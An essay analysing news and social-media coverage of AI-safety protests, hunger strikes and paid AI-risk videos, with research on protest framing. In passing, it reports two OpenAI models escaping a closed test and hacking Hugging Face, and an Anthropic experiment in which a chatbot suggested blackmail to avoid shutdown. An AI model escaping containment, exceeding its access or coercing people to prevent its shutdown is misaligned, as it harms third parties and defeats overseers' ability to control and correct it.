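The protesters' own quotes probably drew attention away from their demands. The stunt didn't, since the report barely describes the mock trial. Louis Bergman, who had flown in from Philadelphia, told Loubser that AI was going to "kill you and your kids", and Bibby said it was "incredibly likely" that everyone would die if anyone built it. Few reporters would choose to lead with the definition of "deployed" over quotes like these.

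The complaint made a bigger headline two months later, without any theatre. Nolan's Fortune article, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025), reported that 60 politicians had signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, about the late safety report. Fortune was already interested and had been asking Google about its testing. Even so, the specific grievance made the headline with the signed letter, which it had not done in the Tribune with the mock trial. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, thinks most of the group's results come from volunteers quietly lobbying politicians, though the protests are more visible.

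Costumes can dominate a report even when protesters didn't design them for the cameras. New York Luddites held a "show trial" of OpenAI and asked onlookers to stop filming because they dislike smartphones. 404 Media's report still opens with their pointy hats, dancing and chant, and it prints the chant's swear word, which PauseAI's guide would rule out.

### Rogue agents in Bellevue

On a Friday in August 2026, protesters with balloons and whistles entered the lobby of the Bellevue building that houses OpenAI's offices. Some were dressed as rogue "AI agents" in hot pink vests, and they sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, names the organisers as a coalition that includes the Oil & Gas Action Network and QuitGPT. The organisers were not AI safety groups, and GeekWire describes the protest as part of a "Dump Big Tech" campaign directed largely at data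 centres.

The New York Post called the protest "cringeworthy", and an X user suggested it might be "the most unserious protest of all time". GeekWire considered the national coverage a win because it drew attention to the protesters' concerns. That view is too generous when we don't know how much of the protesters' case reached the Post's readers.

GeekWire's own article is better evidence that the joke worked. The song makes no sense unless the reader knows that two OpenAI models had escaped a closed test the month before, so the reporter had to explain the incident. The models had reportedly carried out about 17,600 hacking actions in four days and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. A generic robot costume would not have required this explanation. The article also lists worries about data centres, energy and an AI race, but it doesn't say what the protesters wanted OpenAI to do.

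The mockery extended to AI safety groups. In a September article, Eastman presented the Bellevue protest and Stop the AI Race's San Francisco rally as examples of the same "manufactured" panic.

### Is spectacle a bad bargain?

The sociologist Todd Gitlin led Students for a Democratic Society, an American student group, before he studied how CBS News and The New York Times covered it in the 1960s. In *The Whole World Is Watching* (1980), he argued that a movement needs the press to reach the public, but that journalists tend to report its drama instead of its cause. The movement then has to do something more dramatic to stay in the news. It also attracts recruits who join because of what they saw on television, and the coverage gradually changes the movement.

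Sarah Sobieraj's *Soundbitten* (2011) examines some 50 activist groups around the American presidential campaigns of 2000 and 2004. The groups put enormous effort into attracting reporters, but most got almost no coverage. Journalists wanted activists to seem authentic and distrusted their rehearsed lines and staged events. Some groups were so busy with the press that they neglected passers-by.

At least until 2026, the AI protests support the claim that the press rewards spectacle. Gazetteer SF notes that Stop AI's "scattered media attention" has gone to its higher-profile protests, such as the fast outside Anthropic. During the 2025 fasts, a critic told Trazzi online that a hunger strike draws attention only if someone knows how to make it go viral. Trazzi replied that Business Insider had already published two articles and that he had given three interviews in a day.

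Gitlin's claim that drama replaces the cause fits less well here. A subpoena and an arrest drew The Daily Beast and KQED, which then explained why the defendants feared extinction. Coverage tends to omit the protesters' specific request, and can do so even without any spectacle. For example, the summary of Torrez's report on the Dreamforce rally reduces the request for a conditional promise from AI companies to "disapproval of artificial intelligence".

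The protests show some signs of escalation. Stop AI went from blocking a road in September 2024 to chaining doors five months later, and Reichstadter went on to fast for 30 days. But the group had planned repeated arrests from the start, so a desire for coverage need not explain the arrests. By 2026 it was turning to ordinary demonstrations at City Hall, whereas Gitlin would predict escalation.

Sobieraj's point about authenticity is harder for the organisers to answer. Eastman took matching T-shirts as a sign of hidden backers. Even Sloan, a delighted participant in the July 2026 march, wondered in passing in *Stop AI march*, "Who paid for the marching band … ?" PauseAI's guide avoids one of the mistakes Sobieraj describes by telling protesters to hand out flyers and talk to people in the street.

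A slogan that states the demand has the best chance of surviving into news coverage. KQED put "Freeze AI Now" in its headline in October 2026, so the headline included what the protesters wanted. Trazzi's demand is harder to fit on a sign because it is conditional.

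## How are the protests received on social media and online forums?

Michaël Trazzi posted his full demand on X, including its condition. The Stop AI organiser Remmelt Ellen copied the text to the forum LessWrong on 6 September 2025 under the title *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, with a link to the original. Reporters covering the fasts often started from posts like these.

### From post to article

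For the first Futurism article on Guido Reichstadter's fast, Wilkins used the statement on LessWrong and a photograph from X. The San Francisco Standard visited Reichstadter and also drew on an X post. Reichstadter wrote a closing statement when he stopped after 30 days, and Morgan quotes its attack on a "malignant conspiracy" against the safety of the human race. Morgan later contacted him through mutual acquaintances on X.

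Elliot Callender's fast in November 2026 is easier to trace. Callender posted on X that a second person had joined him on the second day. On 27 November, Ferreira covered the protest for Tom's Hardware, with "Activists" in the headline. Davis saw that article, went to Callender's account and published less than six hours later, mentioning the second faster without a name. TechSpot identified the second faster as Sky Parker and reported that Parker planned to fast for four days. InternetUA was still reporting that plan late on 28 November, although the four days were probably over by then if Parker had started on the second day and kept to the plan.

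Davis was cautious about what an account on X can establish, and introduced the striker as "someone going by the name Elliot Callender". The article includes his Thanksgiving post, which shows supporters around a table of empty plates, but its top image is an agency photograph of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Mission Local sent a photographer to the building, and Pho named Callender without qualification.

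Protesters' accounts of their conversations with company staff are harder to check than the length of a fast. According to InternetUA, Callender said that several Anthropic employees had been sympathetic, as had some people he believed were connected with the investment firm a16z. Trazzi also reported support from DeepMind employees. Both men may have described these talks accurately, but people tend to be kind to someone who hasn't eaten for days, so a reporter would need to ask the employees whether they agreed with the protesters.

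Activists also publish their own interviews. In *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed*, posted on LessWrong, Reichstadter explained how he thought personal sacrifice changes policy. He cited the civil rights campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, where he said police arrested 5,000 schoolchildren. He said the arrests changed how the whole country saw the issue and led to the Civil Rights Act. The hunger strike against AI was far smaller, with three men fasting.

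### Critics who share the fear

Many people on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum think AI could kill everyone, so their objections to the fasts were mostly about tactics.

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Reichstadter's fast was closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest, and reported the post about it to the moderators. The commenter argued that a hunger strike can work by coercing its target or by attracting attention, but that this one could not coerce anyone and would get attention almost entirely from people who already agreed. The commenter therefore saw only harm to Reichstadter and a risk that others would copy him to get the same attention. The commenter was wrong about who would pay attention, since several general news outlets covered the fast. Others did follow Reichstadter, as the commenter had warned.

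Another user replied that effective altruists are too quick to call such tactics useless. This user had reviewed the evidence on large nonviolent protests and was about 90% confident that they work, but said hunger strikes might be too different for that evidence to apply. Seven people had marked their agreement and nobody had disagreed. The user then suggested that critics of a tactic may be more likely to comment, which would make a forum look more hostile than it is.

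Supporters argued that a hunger strike could influence a company's staff. Trazzi defended Reichstadter's choice to strike at Anthropic, which some readers considered the most careful of the companies. He wrote that many Anthropic employees care about safety, so a hunger striker at the entrance would start arguments inside. He added that Amodei had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI and would look inconsistent if he treated the striker badly. Trazzi also predicted that strikes at other companies would probably follow, and a few hours later he began his own at one of them.

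A LessWrong user who had talked to Trazzi beforehand thought his position was weak. The user argued that DeepMind could ignore him if he wasn't willing to die, and should still ignore him if he was, even though he would be throwing away a life he could have spent on the cause. According to this user, Trazzi answered that others might join if he went first. Denys Sheremet did, though only for "1-3 weeks", which is too short to be a serious threat to starve to death. Someone objected that recruiting others makes matters worse if they are willing to take greater risks than the person who recruited them.

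A later comment in the thread was more favourable. Trazzi had written on X about conversations with two sympathetic DeepMind employees and with David Silver, a researcher there whom the commenter described as vaguely sympathetic, and this was more than the commenter had expected.

### Mikhail Samin and Michaël Trazzi

The longest argument was between Trazzi and Mikhail Samin, who belongs to the same movement and wrote that he would give his own life for a small chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. Samin respected the strikers' courage but wished they hadn't started the hunger strike, which he called "vibe-protesting". He thought a hunger strike needs a just demand, a sound strategy, a group of supporters, and a target who will either give in or look like a villain for refusing, and he didn't think AI companies would give in to a few outsiders. He also thought a fast shows how strongly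 someone believes something without explaining why the belief is correct, so it could easily make the strikers' views seem more marginal.

Trazzi replied that most of this applied to Reichstadter, not him. He wanted DeepMind only to promise to stop if its rivals did, which he thought reasonable given what its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had already said about safety. He had not presented Hassabis as a villain. He pointed to the press interest and to encouragement from passers-by, including employees of Google, Meta and Sony, and offered to revisit the question at the end of the year.

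Samin agreed that his criticism was mainly of Reichstadter, but he also objected that a hunger strike makes the target look bad for letting someone suffer, whether or not the striker wants that. He added that the other companies would almost certainly never agree to stop unless the American government made them, so it would be better to ask DeepMind to call for government action.

Another user thought Samin had missed the point of the demand. DeepMind could make the promise with little risk of having to act on it, because its rivals were unlikely to meet the condition, and the promise would still be a publicity victory for people who want a pause. Samin answered that a promise with a condition nobody will meet changes nothing. Neither expected the promise to stop any training, but they disagreed about how much a public statement from Hassabis would matter.

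Samin said he would "(somewhat) change" his mind if a press report with a good message went viral in the United States. He also invited Trazzi to post predictions in advance, and one participant set up an email to remind them both on 20 December.

Trazzi followed up with a 22-minute documentary, which he announced on 8 January 2026 in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race* and called the best answer he could give Samin. The press coverage he listed does not meet Samin's test, because two of the three outlets he named are British and being featured is not the same as going viral. But Samin underestimated how much of the argument reporters would include, although Business Insider's summary omitted Trazzi's condition.

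### What can anyone know about X, TikTok and YouTube?

The public's reaction on the big platforms is much harder to judge. A theatre audience booed when Sam Altman was subpoenaed in November 2025, but people online may have reacted differently. In covering Callender's fast, Davis and TechSpot report what he posted but give no view counts, and the sympathetic conversations he describes were with people he met in the street.

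Even accurate view counts would be hard to interpret, because X, TikTok and YouTube choose which posts to recommend, and outsiders can't see how often a platform offered a post to people who scrolled past it. A post may get few views because people weren't interested or because the platform rarely offered it to them. Replies come only from people who saw the post and cared enough to write.

The wording of a title can also change how many people watch a video, which makes view counts an unreliable measure of public concern about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the YouTuber Drew Spartz told an audience in Berkeley about a video that had flopped at first. It covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached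 10 million views.

### Who pays for the videos?

Spartz was speaking at the end of an eight-week fellowship that required video creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. Several AI safety organisations now pay for this kind of work. According to the same article, the lobbying group ControlAI got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTuber got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million.

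The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, had paid for 30 projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Six months of that spending would exceed PauseAI's total budget from 2023 to mid-2026. On its *Digital Media Accelerator* page, the institute invites proposals for explainers, podcasts and TikTok accounts. In September 2026 it gave priority to videos about the race to replace people, harmful incidents and the loss of control over AI.

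Organisers justify the spending by the attention it buys. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, a pitch for a paid three-month programme, estimates that each dollar brings about 120 minutes of viewing and calls this "attention arbitrage". The estimate measures only viewing time, and people may watch without changing their minds.

Trazzi is part of this world too. In his Manifund funding proposal, *Grow an AI safety TikTok channel*, he reports raising $143,000 in twelve months for a documentary about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Almost all of it came from an earlier grant through Manifund, a site where people seek money for charitable projects, and $20,000 came from the Future of Life Institute. He had been paid to make films about AI safety, which helps explain why his fast produced a documentary, but these grants are not evidence that anyone paid him to fast.

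Not all creators who accept the money share the funders' fears. Hank Green, who made the sponsored SciShow episode, told the reporter that he wanted viewers to hear a range of opinions and that he leaned towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Janet Oganah, a fellow who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, talks about AI mainly in terms of work and jobs. *Why I'm posting AI safety related clips on TikTok* gives a practical reason: short videos may be neglected and may reach people who don't watch long ones.

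Critics say that paying people to warn about AI makes concern about it look more spontaneous than it is. The writer Sleepy makes this case in *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is creating AI anxiety for us?", 2026), a commentary published on the Chinese site Huxiu. It opens with the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who said in a September 2026 video that she had refused a lobbying firm's offer of money to warn that AI would destroy humanity. She said the firm had already written the script and chosen the papers to cite, and would not name its client. Sleepy also describes a campaign called Protect What's Human, whose public relations firm was looking for builders, teachers, parents and veterans to appear in its videos.

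The charge seems partly justified. A Manifund proposal to pay creators with 10,000 to 100,000 followers lists being seen as "authentic and relatable" among their advantages. If viewers trust a creator for seeming independent, the funder is buying some of that trust. The Future of Life Institute requires creators to disclose its support, which answers much of the objection if the notice is easy to see. Hossenfelder's story is weaker evidence against the institute or the protest groups, because nobody has identified the client.

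Sleepy accuses the AI industry's allies of using the same methods, saying that Build American AI offered creators $5,000 for each optimistic post. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reports that the group, an offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future, campaigns for federal rules on AI instead of state ones.

Some paid posts appear to have attacked the safety movement. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a November 2026 investigation by Philip Dowdell, identifies more than 80 influencers on X who were probably paid to promote articles, most of which favoured the industry and some of which criticised "AI doomers". Dowdell found them by following shortened links that all passed through one tracking address, which he connects to the marketing company Urban Legend. The links are good evidence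 of a coordinated campaign, though they don't show what each person received. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic isn't neutral in the dispute, since it is linked to The Midas Project, a watchdog that scrutinises AI companies.

Most of the posts gave no sign that anyone had paid for them. One influencer labeled a post as an advertisement, and the post named Build American AI.

Technology companies also pay creators far larger sums to promote AI products. Google and Microsoft have offered some creators $400,000 to $600,000 for campaigns lasting several months, according to Entrepreneur's *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000*. One $600,000 deal would cover six months of the Future of Life Institute's planned spending on videos. Some creators turned the companies down, including one who didn't want to support something that would make it harder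 for "normal people to make a living".

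## Does the portrayal change what readers think of the protesters?

Researchers test whether a report changes what people think of protesters by randomly assigning readers to different reports, asking everyone the same questions and comparing the answers. A brief search found no such experiment on AI protesters or hunger strikers. The evidence comes from studies of other protesters, mostly anarchists, animal rights campaigners and climate campaigners, and from a few tests of messages about AI.

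### Several reports of one protest

McLeod and Detenber (1999), in *Framing effects of television news coverage of social protest*, showed viewers one of three television stories about the same anarchist protest. Some stories supported the status quo more than others, for example by relying on officials and leaving out the protesters' views. Viewers of the stories that supported the status quo more were more critical of the protesters and less critical of the police. They identified less with the protesters and were less likely to support their right to express themselves. They also thought the protest was less effective, less newsworthy and less popular with the public.

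A newer experiment tested written articles with frames like those Kilgo and Harlow counted in American newspapers. Readers supported the protesters more after reading articles with a debate frame, which presents the protesters' cause as legitimate, than after reading articles with riot or confrontation frames. But readers' earlier opinion of the movement affected their support more than the frame did.

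In two older experiments on news about the Ku Klux Klan, people who saw the story framed as a free speech issue were more tolerant of the Klan than people who saw it framed as a public order issue. The framing changed how much weight people gave to public order. Similarly, a column about an ambulance stuck behind an AI march may make readers care more about traffic, even if everything in it is true.

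Most readers have probably never heard of PauseAI or Stop AI, so they have no earlier opinion of the groups. The way a report portrays them could therefore influence readers more than it would for a famous movement, though nobody has tested this.

### The cost of extreme tactics

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, three of them preregistered (the researchers fixed their plans in advance). The psychology site Psyciencia gives the total sample as 3,399. The researchers defined extreme protest as action that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In all six experiments, participants supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics. In five, they also supported its central cause less. These effects largely did not depend on participants' ideology or their earlier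 views on the issue.

According to the researchers, observers think the action is immoral, so they feel less emotionally connected to the movement, identify with it less and then support it less. The "dilemma" is that the same action can also raise awareness and pressure institutions. An earlier version of the paper, *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, found that activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they believed these would win popular support.

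Michaël Trazzi gave a different reason for fasting outside Google DeepMind, telling Transformer that you pressure a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". He also thought the public already agreed with him about regulation, so it was "not a question of convincing them as much as telling them". If he is right, a protester could accept losing some popularity to get attention.

James Ozden, who founded the research organisation Social Change Lab, thinks the experiments exaggerate the harm done by extreme protests. His critique in *Feinberg et al., 2020* points out that everyone in such a study sees a protest, mild or extreme, while in ordinary life far more people hear about the extreme one. Ozden has a stake in the question because he has worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, but his point about exposure is correct. *Social movements and public opinion in the United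 States*, which followed 14 American movements between 2017 and 2022, found that protests generate substantial internet activity.

Whether the extra attention helps depends on how it changes readers' views. Suppose a quiet picket reaches 10,000 people and wins over 3 in 100, while a blockade reaches 100,000 and wins over 1 in 100. The picket gains 300 supporters and the blockade gains 1,000. But if the blockade puts off 1 in 100, the movement loses 1,000 supporters, and more coverage adds to the loss. To find out whether the blockade wins people over or puts them off, researchers need to compare people who read about it with people who read about no protest.

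### Can a radical group help a moderate one?

A group that uses extreme tactics may lose support and still affect how people see its milder allies. Readers might lump the two together and think worse of both, which psychologists call assimilation. Or they might find the milder group reasonable by comparison, which is a contrast effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both possibilities with 2,772 people.

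In the first experiment, about 1,100 people read about two animal rights groups. The first group's goals and tactics varied between participants. It wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or blocked traffic, kept people out of meat companies' offices, threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of the second group, which sang, chanted and made speeches outside farms and company headquarters, much as PauseAI does outside DeepMind. The researchers preregistered the second experiment, which used climate groups.

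The table shows average answers. The experiments used different scales, so the last column gives each difference in standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary from person to person), calculated from the published figures.

| Measure | First group used radical tactics | First group used moderate tactics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the first group, animal rights | 2.99 | 3.94 | −0.49 |
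| Support for the second group, animal rights | 5.25 | 5.01 | +0.14 |
| Support for the second group, climate | 73.15 | 69.31 | +0.14 |
| Willingness to act for the second group, climate | 53.13 | 48.88 | +0.13 |

These results favour contrast over assimilation, but the benefit to the milder group is small. If you picked at random one person who had read about the radical tactics and one who hadn't, the first would support the milder group more strongly only about 54% of the time. The radical group lost more than three times as much support as the milder group gained.

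A radical aim reduced support for the first group more than radical tactics did. Support for it averaged 2.53 when it wanted to end all use of animals and 4.46 when it wanted better farms. The first group's aim had no clear effect on support for the second group.

Stop AI has used blockades to pursue a radical aim, a permanent ban on AGI. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics raised support for the milder group from 4.90 to 5.32 when the radical group had a modest aim, but only from 5.12 to 5.17 when its aim was also radical. The difference between those two effects may be due to chance, which would produce one at least this large about 6% of the time. If the difference is real, PauseAI gains very little support from Stop AI's blockades.

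Simpson and colleagues also warn that their design may encourage participants to contrast the two groups, because they read about both in quick succession. Someone who reads about a blockade in February and a lawful march in June may remember only that "AI protesters" cause trouble. Opponents can encourage this confusion by deliberately associating the moderate group with the radical one. According to Transformer, the writer Anton Leicht similarly warns that a popular movement on AI would expose reasonable organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters".

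Goldman's Fortune guide to PauseAI and Stop AI could have encouraged contrast, because the text set the two groups side by side, or assimilation, because the headline tied both to the attack on Sam Altman's home.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory by surveying people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted a British motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The study didn't randomly assign who heard about the disruption, so a growing interest in climate news could explain part of the link. But unlike the participants in the experiments, these people had learned about a real campaign in their everyday lives.

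Insulate Britain, another British climate group, was unpopular for blocking major roads. Social Change Lab credits the group's protests with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, after which more moderate groups made progress on policy. Insulate Britain declared that its direct action had failed. Cathy Rogers, a researcher at the lab, told Transformer that a radical group can help everyone by drawing attention to an issue, but that violence can leave the whole movement "tarnished".

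### Which messages about AI move people?

Social Change Lab wrote in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that "virtually no empirical research exists" on how to mobilise people around AI governance. It then ran a preregistered trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026, according to the LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act.

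Environmental harms scored 100, the highest on the resulting index. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest. The scores rank the harms and are not percentages of people. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured some actual behaviour. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) and also found that extinction was the weakest theme. They suggest three reasons: people avoid thinking about their own death, they find very rapid change hard to imagine, and a story in which everyone dies has nobody to rescue.

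According to the LessWrong post, the same pattern appears in the turnout at PauseAI's February march, which drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania collected more than 1,800 signatures. That comparison is weak because signing a petition takes far less time than attending a march.

The trial measured willingness to act, not worry. Transformer reports that other research by the lab found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) concludes from this that such weapons are also the most likely to prompt protests. That doesn't follow, because job loss is the first harm people mention in many surveys, yet it came well below environmental harm on the lab's index.

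These findings suggest that a reporter who turns a protest about extinction into one about data centres or jobs may move more readers to act, even though this misdescribes what PauseAI wants. Futurism did something like this in its first article on Guido Reichstadter's fast. A report that keeps to extinction can still affect readers. According to the same LessWrong post, Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States that stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms.

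Human-interest stories can raise concern too. In a study led by Tabi Ward, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about a danger such as deepfakes or harmful chatbots. All the stories raised concern, but those about one identifiable victim raised it more than those that relied on statistics. A hunger striker is an identifiable person who is suffering, but not a victim of AI, so readers may feel for the striker without becoming more worried about the technology.

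Pictures of protesters may also be a poor way to recruit more of them. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a trial, run with Extinction Rebellion, of adverts shown to more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. Images of the effects of climate change worked better than images of protest, according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*. AI protesters have no obvious equivalent of a photo of a flooded street, because superintelligence does not exist yet.

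### How would readers react to a fast?

The findings on extreme protest may not apply to hunger strikes. A fast harms only the person fasting and doesn't stop anyone getting to work, so readers have less reason to think it immoral, which is the first step in the loss of support that *The activist's dilemma* describes. They might still find it hard to identify with someone who would starve over a danger they have barely thought about. Marching may also seem mild by contrast with not eating for 30 days, but readers who have never heard of PauseAI can't make that comparison unless the news story mentions the group.

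Most people know the causes that animal and climate campaigners support, but many people who worry about AI have no settled view on whether companies should pause its development. A report on a hunger strike could be where they first come across the argument for a pause, and if it explains that argument poorly, it might put them off the idea as well as the striker.

An experiment could test this by having three groups each read a different article about the same fast. The articles would have the same length, photograph and basic facts, but one would concentrate on the striker's health and family, another on the oddity of the scene, and the third on the demand and the reasons for it. A fourth group would read about something unrelated. Everyone would then answer questions about their sympathy for the striker, their concern about AI and their support for regulation, and could sign a real petition.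 The researchers would repeat the questions a week later to see which effects had lasted.

The three main measures need to stay separate because a frame could change one and not the others. I expect the health article to raise sympathy the most and the third article to raise support for regulation the most, but Ward's results don't rule out that a personal story would also raise concern more.

The experiment would need about 3,200 readers, 800 for each article, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, the size that Simpson and colleagues found for the milder groups. Social Change Lab's trial had slightly more participants than that. The lab's original proposal to Manifund allowed for only about 200 people per message in each country, enough to detect an effect about twice as large.

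A second experiment could address Ozden's objection by showing people a page of headlines and letting them choose what to read. The headline about how odd the scene was might attract the most clicks even if its article persuaded the fewest readers.
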